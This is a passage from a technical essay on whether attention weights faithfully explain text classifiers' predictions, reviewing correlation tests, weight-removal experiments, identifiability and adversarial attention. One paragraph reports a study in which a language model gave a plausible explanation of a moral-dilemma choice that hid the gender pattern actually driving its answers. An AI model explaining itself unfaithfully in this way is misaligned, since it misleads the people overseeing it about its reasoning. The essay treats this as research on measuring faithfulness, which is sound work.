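| Leave-one-out importance | How much the output changes without one word | Without "waste" the probability is 0.70, so the importance is 0.29 |
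| Comprehensiveness | How far the predicted class's probability falls without the highlighted words | Without "waste" and "time" it is 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.59 |
| Sufficiency | How far that probability falls when only the highlighted words remain | With only "waste" and "time" it is 0.95, so the fall is 0.04, and a small fall is good |

Gradient and leave-one-out importance give each word a score, which researchers can compare with the word's attention weight. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency evaluate a set of words, such as the ten with the largest weights.

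These measures can disagree. If a review contains both "waste" and "awful", and either word alone makes the classifier almost certain, leave-one-out importance is close to zero for both, but removing both might reverse the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of this kind assume that different words contribute independently, an assumption they do not necessarily endorse. Sun adds that removing words can produce unnatural inputs and take away useful context, so the output may change partly because the text is strange.

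How importance is calculated also matters. Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed when they compute gradients, which leaves out any effect a word has by changing the weights. For leave-one-out importance, they rerun the model without the word, so the weights can change.

### The argument against attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace's argument has three premises:

1. If attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, they should agree with other measures of importance.
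2. They should also be exclusive, meaning that substantially different weights should give a different prediction.
3. Attention weights in common recurrent models often fail both requirements.

The weights in those models would then not be faithful explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the two requirements consistency and exclusivity. Jain and Wallace describe them as properties that "we might expect", which is weaker than a definition of faithfulness. Someone can therefore accept every experimental result and still reject the conclusion.

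Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the consistency requirement, but others do not. Chaszczewicz (2023) explains in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that using agreement as a test assumes that one of the measures is nearly ideal. Neely and colleagues (2021) found little correlation among a range of measures, so a low correlation with attention need not mean that attention is the faulty measure. Jain and Wallace themselves say that gradient and leave-one-out importance are not ground truth.

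The objection is weaker when someone uses a heatmap to make a specific claim. If they say that "waste" has a high weight, so the prediction would change without it, leave-one-out importance tests that claim directly, whether or not it is an ideal measure of importance in general. But a heatmap alone doesn't imply this, and someone who only wants to know what the layer combined has no reason to expect the weights to match leave-one-out importance.

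### An explanation or the explanation

The exclusivity requirement is somewhat intuitive. Jain and Wallace found other weights for the movie review that emphasized "was" instead of "waste" and left the prediction at 0.01, where 0 means negative. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible, so neither heatmap should persuade anyone.

Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". In one of the datasets, the average review has 179 tokens, which the classifier reduces to a single number. Many different weightings can produce the same number, so we learn little about the weighting the model used by finding another that does.

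In the three-token example, suppose the classifier reads only the first entry of the output. The original weights give 0.755, of which the first token contributes 0.665. Reversing the weights also gives 0.755, but the third token now contributes 0.665. The trained model performed only the first calculation, so the original weights still explain where its 0.755 came from. But the identical result rules out the claim that the model made its prediction because it weighted the tokens this way and would otherwise have predicted something else.

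Jain and Wallace accept that weights might give a sufficient reason without listing every reason, and that this may be good enough for some purposes, but they would still want a model to highlight all the plausible explanations. That seems right for an audit. If a hiring model would reject an applicant either for a missing qualification or for her gender, a heatmap that shades only the qualification hides the gender bias the auditor is looking for.

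Whether attention weights explain a prediction also depends on what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that if it only has to be plausible, exclusivity is irrelevant, because a decision can have several plausible explanations. The test would then be to ask people. If an explanation has to show which inputs were responsible for the output, they consider the exclusivity requirement well defined and the search for alternative weights worthwhile. They still object that Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately for each text without training a model to produce them.

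Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions about reasoning. They link Jain and Wallace's test to the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. Neither assumption is safe, since two people can correctly work out the same sum using different methods.

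Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that counterexamples are strong evidence against an explanation method. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it must lose information and will be wrong for some inputs. A standard that allowed no errors would reject every method. They therefore propose measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. For attention, this would mean measuring how often the weights mislead and in which of these cases.

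### Two recent definitions

Researchers have since proposed definitions that do not require either agreement with other measures or exclusivity. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, count an explanation as faithful to the extent that people who have read it can better forecast the model's answers to similar questions. The observer sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts its answer to a slightly different question, once with the model's explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

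gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.85, the gain is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. A negative gain means that the explanations mislead.

Mayne and colleagues applied the test to language models' explanations of their own answers, with other language models as observers. Across 18 models, the gain was between 11% and 37%. They also found plausible explanations that were unfaithful. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would not intervene. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

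The same test for attention would give some observers a heatmap along with the prediction and check whether they predict the model's output on a slightly edited text better than observers without a heatmap. The weights would not have to match gradients or be the only ones that fit the prediction. But incomplete explanations would score lower: if "waste" and "awful" are each enough for a negative prediction, observers who see only "waste" shaded would wrongly expect the prediction to change when an editor removes that word. The result would also depend on the observers and the edits chosen. A high score would show that heatmaps carry information about the model's behavior, which is a slightly weaker claim than that they describe its reasoning.

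Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set a stricter standard. The scores in an explanation must predict the effects of a specified set of interventions, such as masking a word, within a stated tolerance. Training must also have prepared the model to handle those interventions, because otherwise the output may only show how the model reacts to unfamiliar input.

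Attention weights cannot meet the first condition on their own. A weight of 0.665 on "waste" does not indicate how much the output will change when someone masks the word, or even in which direction, since weights are never negative. Researchers would have to supply a rule that turns weights into predicted changes, and then test the rule along with the weights.

The second condition excludes much of the evidence on both sides of the dispute. A classifier trained only on complete texts is not prepared for missing words, and ordinary training doesn't prepare it for shuffled attention weights either. Under this definition, the classifier's training alone would disqualify its attention weights as an explanation of what happens when a word is missing. Madsen and colleagues have an interest in such a strict condition, because their company, Guide Labs, trains its own model with masked words to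 meet it. But Sun raises the same worry about unfamiliar inputs, and it applies to any experiment that deletes words or replaces attention weights in a model trained without such changes.

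## Do attention weights agree with other measures of importance?

Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance. To test this, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, gradient importance and leave-one-out importance, then compared the rankings. Agreement was weak in recurrent models and much stronger in a simpler model that processes each word separately. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, and how much the weak agreement counts against attention depends partly on that choice.

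### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of tokens at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same token first and discordant if they don't. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n tokens, and if no tokens tie,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a model gives these values to the phrase "a waste of time":

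| Token | Attention weight | Gradient importance |
|---|---|---|
| waste | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| time | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| of | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| a | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The rankings disagree on only one of the six pairs, "of" and "a", so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without ties, the share of pairs that the two rankings order the same way is (1 + τ)/2, here 83%, which is easier to interpret than tau itself. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes a method for explaining predictions, measures disagreement between complete rankings as the share of pairs they order differently, (1 − τ)/2.

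Tau ignores the size of the differences, so it would still be 0.67 if "waste" had 0.97 of the weight and the other three tokens shared the rest in the same order. It also counts every pair equally, so it would be 0.67 if the rankings swapped "waste" and "time" instead of "of" and "a", although anyone reading the heatmap would care much more about that swap.

### Weak agreement in recurrent models

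Jain and Wallace used twelve datasets. In seven, the task was to sort texts into two classes, such as positive and negative movie reviews, or hospital discharge summaries with and without a diabetes code. In four, it was to answer questions about a passage, and in one, it was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

For each test text, they compared the attention weights with gradient importance, ignoring whether a word's effect was positive or negative, and with leave-one-out importance. They measured leave-one-out importance as the total variation distance between the predictions with and without the word. They calculated one tau per text for each measure, then averaged the taus over the texts. The ranges below cover the classes in a dataset.

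| Dataset | Recurrent, gradient | Recurrent, leave-one-out | Separate words, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| IMDB movie reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia (chronic or acute) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN news questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI 2 (questions needing two facts) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
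| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

For the recurrent model, the mean correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 on 20 Newsgroups to 0.47 on Diabetes. This means that they ordered between 54% and about 74% of pairs of tokens the same way, whereas unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. The correlation was statistically significant for every text in the Diabetes set, but those texts average 1,858 tokens, and even a weak correlation is significant in texts that long. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

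They suggest that agreement was better on Diabetes because a few words are nearly enough to show that a patient has the disease. Their gradient results don't fit this explanation very well, because mean agreement was lower for the positive class (0.38), where those words occur, than for the negative class (0.47).

### Why mixing lowers agreement

In the simpler model, the correlations with gradients ran from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the mixing of words in the hidden states explains the recurrent model's lower values, and the arithmetic of the gradient supports this. Let rₛₜ be how fast the output would respond to word t through the hidden state at position s, before weighting. In the simpler model, a word affects only its own hidden state, so its gradient importance is

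gₜ = αₜ · |rₜₜ|

In the recurrent model, the word can affect the output through every hidden state:

gₜ = |Σₛ αₛ rₛₜ|

If the positions of two words have attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and every response is 1, the words' gradient importances in the simpler model are also 0.8 and 0.2. A recurrent encoder mixes the words, so the first hidden state might respond 0.3 to the first word and 0.7 to the second, while the second hidden state responds only to the second word, with a response of 1. The first word's importance is then 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the second's is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76. The second word now ranks higher, although the attention weights are the same.

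The formula also builds in some of the agreement in the simpler model, because the attention weight is a factor in the gradient. Leave-one-out importance doesn't explicitly include this factor, but a large weight should still mean a large effect, because deleting a word from the simpler model removes that word's hidden state without changing the others. The correlation between attention and leave-one-out importance was on average about 0.375 higher in the simpler model than in the recurrent one.

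The simpler model also ignores word order, so mixing is not the only difference between the two. It did markedly worse at question answering, which produced both its lowest and highest correlations (0.48 on CNN and 0.84 on bAbI 2). The contrast is just as clear on the two-class datasets, where the comparison is fairest because the models performed about equally well. There, the simpler model's correlations ran from 0.65 to 0.81 and the recurrent model's from 0.08 to 0.47.

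### Removing weights at the attention layer

If mixing in the encoder were the only problem, attention weights would still rank the hidden states correctly, even when they ranked the words badly. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this weaker claim, which they describe as the lowest standard of interpretability for attention. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran only the part of the model after the attention layer. In the three-token example with weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, removing the first token leaves weights of 0, 0.731 and 0.269. Rescaling keeps the weighted sum from shrinking to a size that never occurred in training.

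Serrano and Smith's models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models had a single attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with one attention layer that combined the words in each sentence and another that combined the sentences. Serrano and Smith changed only the last attention layer, so in a hierarchical model they removed whole sentences.

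They first compared the effect of removing the item with the highest weight with that of removing another item chosen at random. In the vast majority of cases, removing the highest-weighted item changed the output probabilities more. In most of the exceptions, the two items had similar weights and similar effects. But even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

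They then counted how often each removal changed the model's decision. For the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith reported these percentages of test texts:

| Dataset | Both removals change it | Only the highest-weighted | Only the random | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 0.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 2.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
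| Yelp | 1.5 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 87.7 |

When only one of the removals changed the decision, it was usually the removal of the highest-weighted sentence, by nearly nine to one on IMDB and nearly three to one on Amazon. The weights therefore carry information about importance. But removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the decision in only 9% to 14% of texts, which surprised Serrano and Smith because these models typically choose among ten or fewer sentences. Most people would infer from a heatmap with one darkly shaded sentence that the decision depends on that sentence, but in these tests it usually didn't.

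### Removing items until the decision changes

Removing one sentence may not change a model's decision, because other sentences can supply the same evidence. A Yahoo question about sports, for example, might mention sports in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items cumulatively, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. Ideally, they would have compared the attention ranking with the smallest set of items that changes the decision, but finding that set means trying every combination, which is impractical for long texts. They instead compared it with three other rankings: a random one, one by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and one by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

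Removing weights in order of attention often changed the decision in fewer removals than a random order did, but ordering by gradient usually took fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order took fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient order took fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by the product of gradient and weight often reduced the number of removals slightly further.

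The gradient has an advantage over attention weights because it measures how the output responds to a weight, and so depends on the hidden state and on the classifier after it. It also has a sign. A hidden state with a large weight may push the output away from the predicted class, so that removing it makes the model more certain. The gradient is then negative, and the hidden state ranks low by gradient but near the top by attention. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) criticizes most tests of attention for checking the size of a feature's importance and ignoring its direction. Jain and Wallace's correlations also ignore direction, so attention's lack of a sign cannot explain the low values they found.

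Of the 24 models, 8 of which had no encoder, 14 changed their decision less often when the gradient's top-ranked item was removed than when attention's was. The gradient's advantage must therefore come mainly from texts where the decision changes only after several items are removed, which test how well a ranking identifies items that matter together.

The type of encoder made a large difference. In the single-layer models with recurrent encoders, the decision often stayed the same until most of the tokens were removed, even though these texts usually have hundreds of tokens. It changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, which mixes each token only with its near neighbors, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as the gradient or better. These results agree with Jain and Wallace's contrast and add to their explanation. A recurrent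 encoder apparently spreads the evidence from a few words over many hidden states, so no small group of hidden states determines the decision. This makes it hard to identify a decisive group from attention weights, even among the vectors they directly apply to.

These tests covered only text classification. Serrano and Smith expect that counting changed decisions would be too crude for translation or language modeling, where the output is one of thousands of words and removing almost any attention weight might change the output word.

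### Neither gradients nor deletion is a ground truth

*Order in the Court* (2021) calls Jain and Wallace's approach "agreement as evaluation". The idea, according to *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), is that two measures are unlikely to agree closely unless both are faithful. High agreement is therefore evidence that both are faithful, but low agreement doesn't show which measure is unfaithful.

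Jain and Wallace's best reply is that gradient and leave-one-out importance agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, with SNLI as the only exception. If one measure disagrees with two that broadly agree, it is reasonable to suspect that measure first. This argument is limited, though, because gradients and deletion both measure how the output responds when a word changes. They could agree for that reason alone, even if attention weights correctly describe something else, the proportions in which the layer combines its hidden states.

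Serrano and Smith's removal test avoids much of this problem because it uses the gradient only to look for smaller sets of inputs whose removal changes the decision. It doesn't assume that the gradient ranks inputs correctly. If removing three sentences chosen by the gradient changes the decision, but removing sentences in order of attention takes six, then the attention order has failed to identify the smallest set, even if the gradient is a poor measure of importance in general. The test still assumes that importance means changing the decision.

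Another approach uses data for which the right answer is known. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* describes an experiment in which Bastings and colleagues (2022) inserted misleading cues into real datasets and checked whether importance measures detected them. They concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. A gradient ranking that is reliable for one classifier may therefore be a poor standard for judging attention in another. The results on planted cues also may not carry over to ordinary data.

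### Unimportant words can dominate tau

A long text has far more unimportant words than important ones, and the order of the unimportant ones may be close to arbitrary. Suppose that attention and gradients agree on the top five words of a 100-word text and on their order, but each ranks the other 95 at random. Of the 4,950 pairs of words, 4,465 consist of two unimportant words. About half of these are concordant by chance and half discordant, so they cancel out, and tau is around (4,950 − 4,465)/4,950 = 0.10. For a text of 115 words, the average length in 20 Newsgroups, it would be 0.09. The reported means for that dataset, 0.08 and 0.13, are therefore compatible with perfect agreement on the five words that a person would notice in a heatmap.

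Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, call tau misleading for this reason. They used Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves and so gives words with large values much more influence. In an ordinary recurrent model with attention, the average Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.80 on IMDB. The models were not identical to Jain and Wallace's, but a difference this large suggests that tau greatly understated the agreement on these datasets. The Pearson correlation was still low on some other datasets, at 0.19 on a dataset of paraphrased questions and 0.16 on bAbI 2.

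Other statistics can instead overstate agreement. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compared attention weights with gradient-based importance on 10,000 images. For most images, tau was about 0.05, but cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, was above 0.7. Cosine similarity is high whenever the numbers in each vector are positive and nearly equal. For example, the weights 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the same weights in reverse order, although tau is −1.

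Jain and Wallace admit that noise from unimportant words may lower tau. They reply that the same noise should have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out importance, and the correlations in the simpler model, but both were higher. Noise is therefore not the only cause. Attention may still identify the important words, though, because the other measures may be more consistent about the unimportant ones. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that agreement is strong for the top few words. *MCIR* measures this separately by dividing the number of tokens in both top-K lists by the number in either. Two top-five lists with four tokens in common would score 4/6 = 0.67, however the other tokens were ranked.

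The removal test starts at the top of the ranking, so low-ranked items affect it less, except in texts whose decision changes only after most tokens are gone. Serrano and Smith also added up the original attention weight of the items removed before the decision changed. In most models, this total was often lower by about 0.25 or more when items were removed in gradient order rather than attention order. They take this as a sign that the rankings also differ substantially near the top.

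### Repeated evidence hides importance

When a review contains both "waste" and "awful" and either word is enough for a negative prediction, attention might give both words large weights. Leave-one-out importance would be low for both, because removing one word leaves the other. The resulting low correlation would come from a flaw in the leave-one-out measure. Gradients can have the same problem, because a small change to any word barely affects a prediction that is almost certain.

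Removing several items only partly solves this problem. Serrano and Smith's models changed their decisions only after many removals, but this alone is not strong evidence against attention, because a review with thirty complaints should remain negative after losing twenty of them. The comparison between rankings is better evidence, since repetition makes the task harder for every ranking and the gradient order still needed fewer removals than the attention order. Even so, as Serrano and Smith point out, an explanation of several hundred tokens would be of little use to a person, whichever ranking produced it.

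Another option is to remove random sets of words. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a measure by Bhatt and colleagues that replaces random sets of a fixed size with neutral values, then correlates the fall in the model's score with the total importance the explanation gave to each set. Sets that include both "waste" and "awful" would reveal their joint effect. But a random set of 10 words from a 100-word review includes both only about 1% of the time, so the correlation would mostly reflect sets that leave at least one of them in the review.

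### Making hidden states less alike

If mixing lowers agreement, a model whose hidden states differ more from each other might have more informative weights. Mohankumar and colleagues measured how alike the hidden states are by their conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of them all:

conicity = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(hᵢ, h̄)

A conicity near 1 means that the vectors all point in nearly the same direction. In ordinary recurrent encoders, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors. When hidden states are nearly the same, their weighted sum is nearly the same for any weights. For example, with hidden states of (1, 0.1), (1, 0) and (1, −0.1), the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give (1, 0.058), and reversing the weights gives (1, −0.058). But a classifier that ignores the first entry and depends heavily on the second could still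 give opposite predictions, so high conicity makes it easier for the weights not to matter but doesn't guarantee it.

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two remedies. One subtracts from each hidden state its component in the direction of the earlier states' average. The other, which they call the Diversity LSTM, leaves the network's design unchanged and adds conicity to the training loss, multiplied by a factor between 0.1 and 0.5, so that training pushes the hidden states apart. These are some of its results, with the ordinary model's value first:

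| Dataset | Conicity | Accuracy (%) | Pearson correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.50 → 0.05 | 93.7 → 92.9 | 0.43 → 0.77 |
| IMDB | 0.69 → 0.08 | 89.5 → 88.5 | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| CNN | 0.45 → 0.06 | 63.1 → 58.2 | 0.58 → 0.75 |
| bAbI 2 | 0.48 → 0.05 | 40.1 → 40.2 | 0.16 → 0.70 |
| SNLI | 0.56 → 0.12 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 0.58 → 0.51 |

Mohankumar and colleagues report an average relative increase of 64.84% in the correlation between attention weights and gradients. A few datasets with very low starting values account for much of that figure, but the average correlation over all 14 rows of their results still rose considerably, from 0.54 to 0.76. Fewer removals in order of attention were also needed to change the decision, and the share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%.

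The fall on SNLI shows that lower conicity doesn't always help. Hidden states can point in different directions and still each contain information from many words, so penalizing their similarity doesn't directly prevent mixing. The results support the claim that recurrent hidden states are part of the problem, but they come from a newly trained model, and the method cannot make the heatmap of an existing classifier more faithful.

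Attention weights are easier to read when they are concentrated on fewer positions, but *Order in the Court* reports that Meister and colleagues (2021) found this reduced agreement with other measures in Jain and Wallace's setup. This may be because the encoder mixes information from many words into each hidden state, so a model that gives weight to only three states can still use thirty words.

### Adding a score for the word itself

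Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, kept the mixed hidden states and added information about the separate words. Their model learns a score s for each word in the vocabulary, which is the same wherever the word appears, and multiplies it into the weighted sum:

output = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ hᵢ

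In the simplest of their three versions, the model learns one number for each vocabulary word, multiplies the word's input vector by that number and adds up the entries of the result to get s. With this version, F1, a measure of classification performance from 0 to 1, did not fall by more than 0.02 in any combination of five datasets, five encoders and two types of attention score.

The evaluation measure was how many words had to be deleted from the input text to change the decision. The figures below give this number as an average fraction of the text, so lower is better.

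| Ranking | Attention score | Without word scores | With word scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | Additive | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Attention weight | Dot product | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Weight × gradient | Additive | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Weight × gradient | Dot product | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The gain was small for the attention weights alone and large for the weights multiplied by their gradients. On the anemia summaries, which average 2,180 words, the number of deletions under the combined ranking fell from 220 to 44. For the attention weights alone, the gain came from encoders that mix words heavily. The fraction fell from 0.56 to 0.48 in one type of recurrent encoder and from 0.57 to 0.45 in another, but rose slightly in the two encoders that mix words little or not at all.

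Adding the word scores made the attention weights worse at identifying the single most important word. With additive attention, deleting the highest-weighted word changed the decision in 8.4% of texts without the word scores and 7.3% with them. With dot-product attention, the figures were 5.4% and 4.3%. This may be because a word's contribution now depends on αᵢ × sᵢ, so a word with a modest weight and a large score can matter more than the word with the largest weight. The gradient with respect to αᵢ includes sᵢ as a factor, so the combined ranking can account for the score, but a heatmap of the attention weights leaves it out.

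## Can different attention weights give the same prediction?

Suppose an attention layer combines three tokens whose values are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) give 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the weights (0, 1, 0) also give 2. A heatmap would shade the two outer tokens in the first case and only the middle token in the second, but the rest of the network would receive the same number and make the same prediction. Jain and Wallace's second premise was that faithful weights should be exclusive, so that substantially different weights give a different prediction. This example shows that the requirement can fail, but not how often it fails in trained models or how different the alternative weights can be.

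### When a head's output determines its weights

The two sets of weights above are among infinitely many that give an output of 2. Adding a multiple of (1, −2, 1) to either set produces another, as long as no weight falls below zero. The output doesn't change because 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 0, and the weights still sum to 1 because 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

Brunner and colleagues worked out the general case for transformer heads. They call the weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely for a given input. A set of changes δᵢ to the weights has no effect on the output if

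Σᵢ δᵢ vᵢ = 0 and Σᵢ δᵢ = 0

If each value vector has d entries, keeping the output fixed gives d equations for the weights, and requiring the weights to sum to 1 gives one more. A text of n tokens has n weights, so they can change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without affecting the output. With three tokens and single-number values, there is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 direction. In BERT-Base, each head's value vectors have 64 entries, so there is at least one such direction for any text of more than 65 tokens, and at least 447 for a text of 512 tokens. The weights can sometimes change in shorter texts too. For example, if two tokens have the same value vector, weight can move between them without affecting the output.

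The softmax makes every weight positive, so there is always some room to change the weights, but the infinitely many alternatives may all be very close to the original. If the weights in the example are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the alternatives run only from (0.97, 0.03, 0) to (0.985, 0, 0.015), and all of them would produce practically the same heatmap. Brunner and colleagues acknowledge this exception for weights that fall almost entirely on one token.

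In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) found a gap in the proof by Brunner and colleagues, who did not check whether a head could compute the alternative weights from queries and keys. The table of scores for a text is the product of the query and key matrices. If keys have 64 entries, at most 64 rows of this table can be linearly independent, however long the text is, so there are many tables of weights that a head cannot produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof implied, though still not always unique. They suggested using shorter keys, or values as long as the model's full vectors, and reported that such models classified text about as well as the standard design.

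Both analyses concern whether the weights can be recovered from the head's output vector, but a prediction contains much less information than that vector. The two-class classifiers in the dispute reduce the attention layer's output to one number, so for a review of 179 tokens, the weights can change in at least 177 independent directions without changing the prediction. Only experiments can show how far a trained model's attention weights can move in those directions.

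### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace first randomly shuffled the attention weights among the positions in each test text 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and measured how far the prediction moved each time. For the negative movie review in which "waste" had a large weight, the median change was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If a prediction depends on one heavily weighted position, shuffling the attention weights should change the prediction most when the largest weight is large. Jain and Wallace found many texts in which the largest weight was high but the median change in the prediction was still small. Most readers of a heatmap of those weights would have concluded that one or two words decided the prediction.

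The main exception was the Diabetes dataset. When the model had predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction greatly. Jain and Wallace again attribute this to the few words that strongly indicate the disease, since the predicted probability drops if those words lose their weight.

### Searching for distant weights

A random shuffle is unlikely to find the most different weights that preserve a prediction, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them directly. They call the results adversarial attention. For each text, the search looks for weights α′ that

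maximize JSD(α′, α) while keeping TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) ≤ ε

α and ŷ are the model's own weights and prediction, and ŷ′ is the prediction with the new weights. The tolerance ε was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where the output has many more possible values. The search produced several alternative sets of weights at once and also pushed them away from each other. Jain and Wallace recorded the largest divergence from α among the alternatives that stayed within the tolerance.

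For many texts, this divergence was close to its maximum of 0.69, meaning the two heatmaps shared almost no shaded positions. Distant alternatives were slightly harder to find when the original weights were concentrated on a few words, but the relationship was weak. Diabetes was again an exception, because the divergence tended to be low for summaries that the model classified as diabetic and high for the others.

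Some alternative attention weights are weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than their divergence from the original weights suggests. One question-answering example reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the adversarial weights in such examples select a different occurrence of the correct word, so the divergence can be large even though a reader would get the same answer from either set of weights. They also note that randomly shuffling the weights had a considerable effect on the CNN news questions, the most open-ended task.

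### Equal weights and new random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that we may learn little about attention from these results if the model can do the task without it. They retrained Jain and Wallace's recurrent classifiers on six two-class datasets with the attention weights fixed at equal values, so the rest of the model could adapt to them. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, where the task is to separate business from world news, but it fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets from their later tests.

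However, a model can depend on attention even when its task doesn't require it. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, replaced the attention weights in trained models with equal weights, without retraining the models. The table compares the two experiments, both of which use the additive attention score. SST is a set of short sentences labeled as positive or negative. The two studies used separately trained models, so the drops in performance are more comparable than the absolute performance.

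| Dataset | F1 when trained with equal weights | F1 when a finished model receives equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 → 0.706 | falls to 0 |
| Anemia | 0.938 → 0.899 | 0.924 → 0.708 |
| IMDB | 0.902 → 0.879 | 0.883 → 0.783 |
| SST | 0.831 → 0.822 | 0.842 → 0.814 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 → 0.934 | 0.909 → 0.811 |
| AG News | 0.964 → 0.960 | 0.959 → 0.936 |

On 20 Newsgroups, a model retrained without learned attention weights did almost as well as one with them, but an already trained model lost about ten points when equal weights replaced its own. To explain a particular model's prediction, we need to know whether that model depends on its weights, so the figures in the last column are more relevant. They do not support dropping 20 Newsgroups as a test case.

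Wiegreffe and Pinter next measured how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs. They trained eight models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters, and compared their attention weights with those of the original model. On SST, the weights were surprisingly similar across seeds. They varied widely on the negative class of Diabetes, which makes the distant alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

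A heatmap may correctly describe its own model, but if another seed would have given quite different weights, a doctor should not treat the shaded words as general signs that a patient doesn't have diabetes.

### An adversary trained on the whole dataset

Wiegreffe and Pinter object to the search mainly because a model computes its attention weights with trained parameters, and no model had learned to produce the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had conceded that the attention layer might be unlikely to assign those weights.

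To find out whether a model can learn such weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model, a, to match the predictions of the original model, b, while using different attention weights:

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ‖α_b)

A larger λ puts more emphasis on different weights and less on matching predictions. The same parameters have to produce the weights for every text, including test texts that the model has not seen in training, so this adversary has much less freedom than a separate search for each text. These were the best adversaries whose weights diverged from the original by at least 0.4 on average:

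| Dataset | Original F1 | Adversary F1 | Mean change in prediction (TVD) | Mean divergence of weights (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

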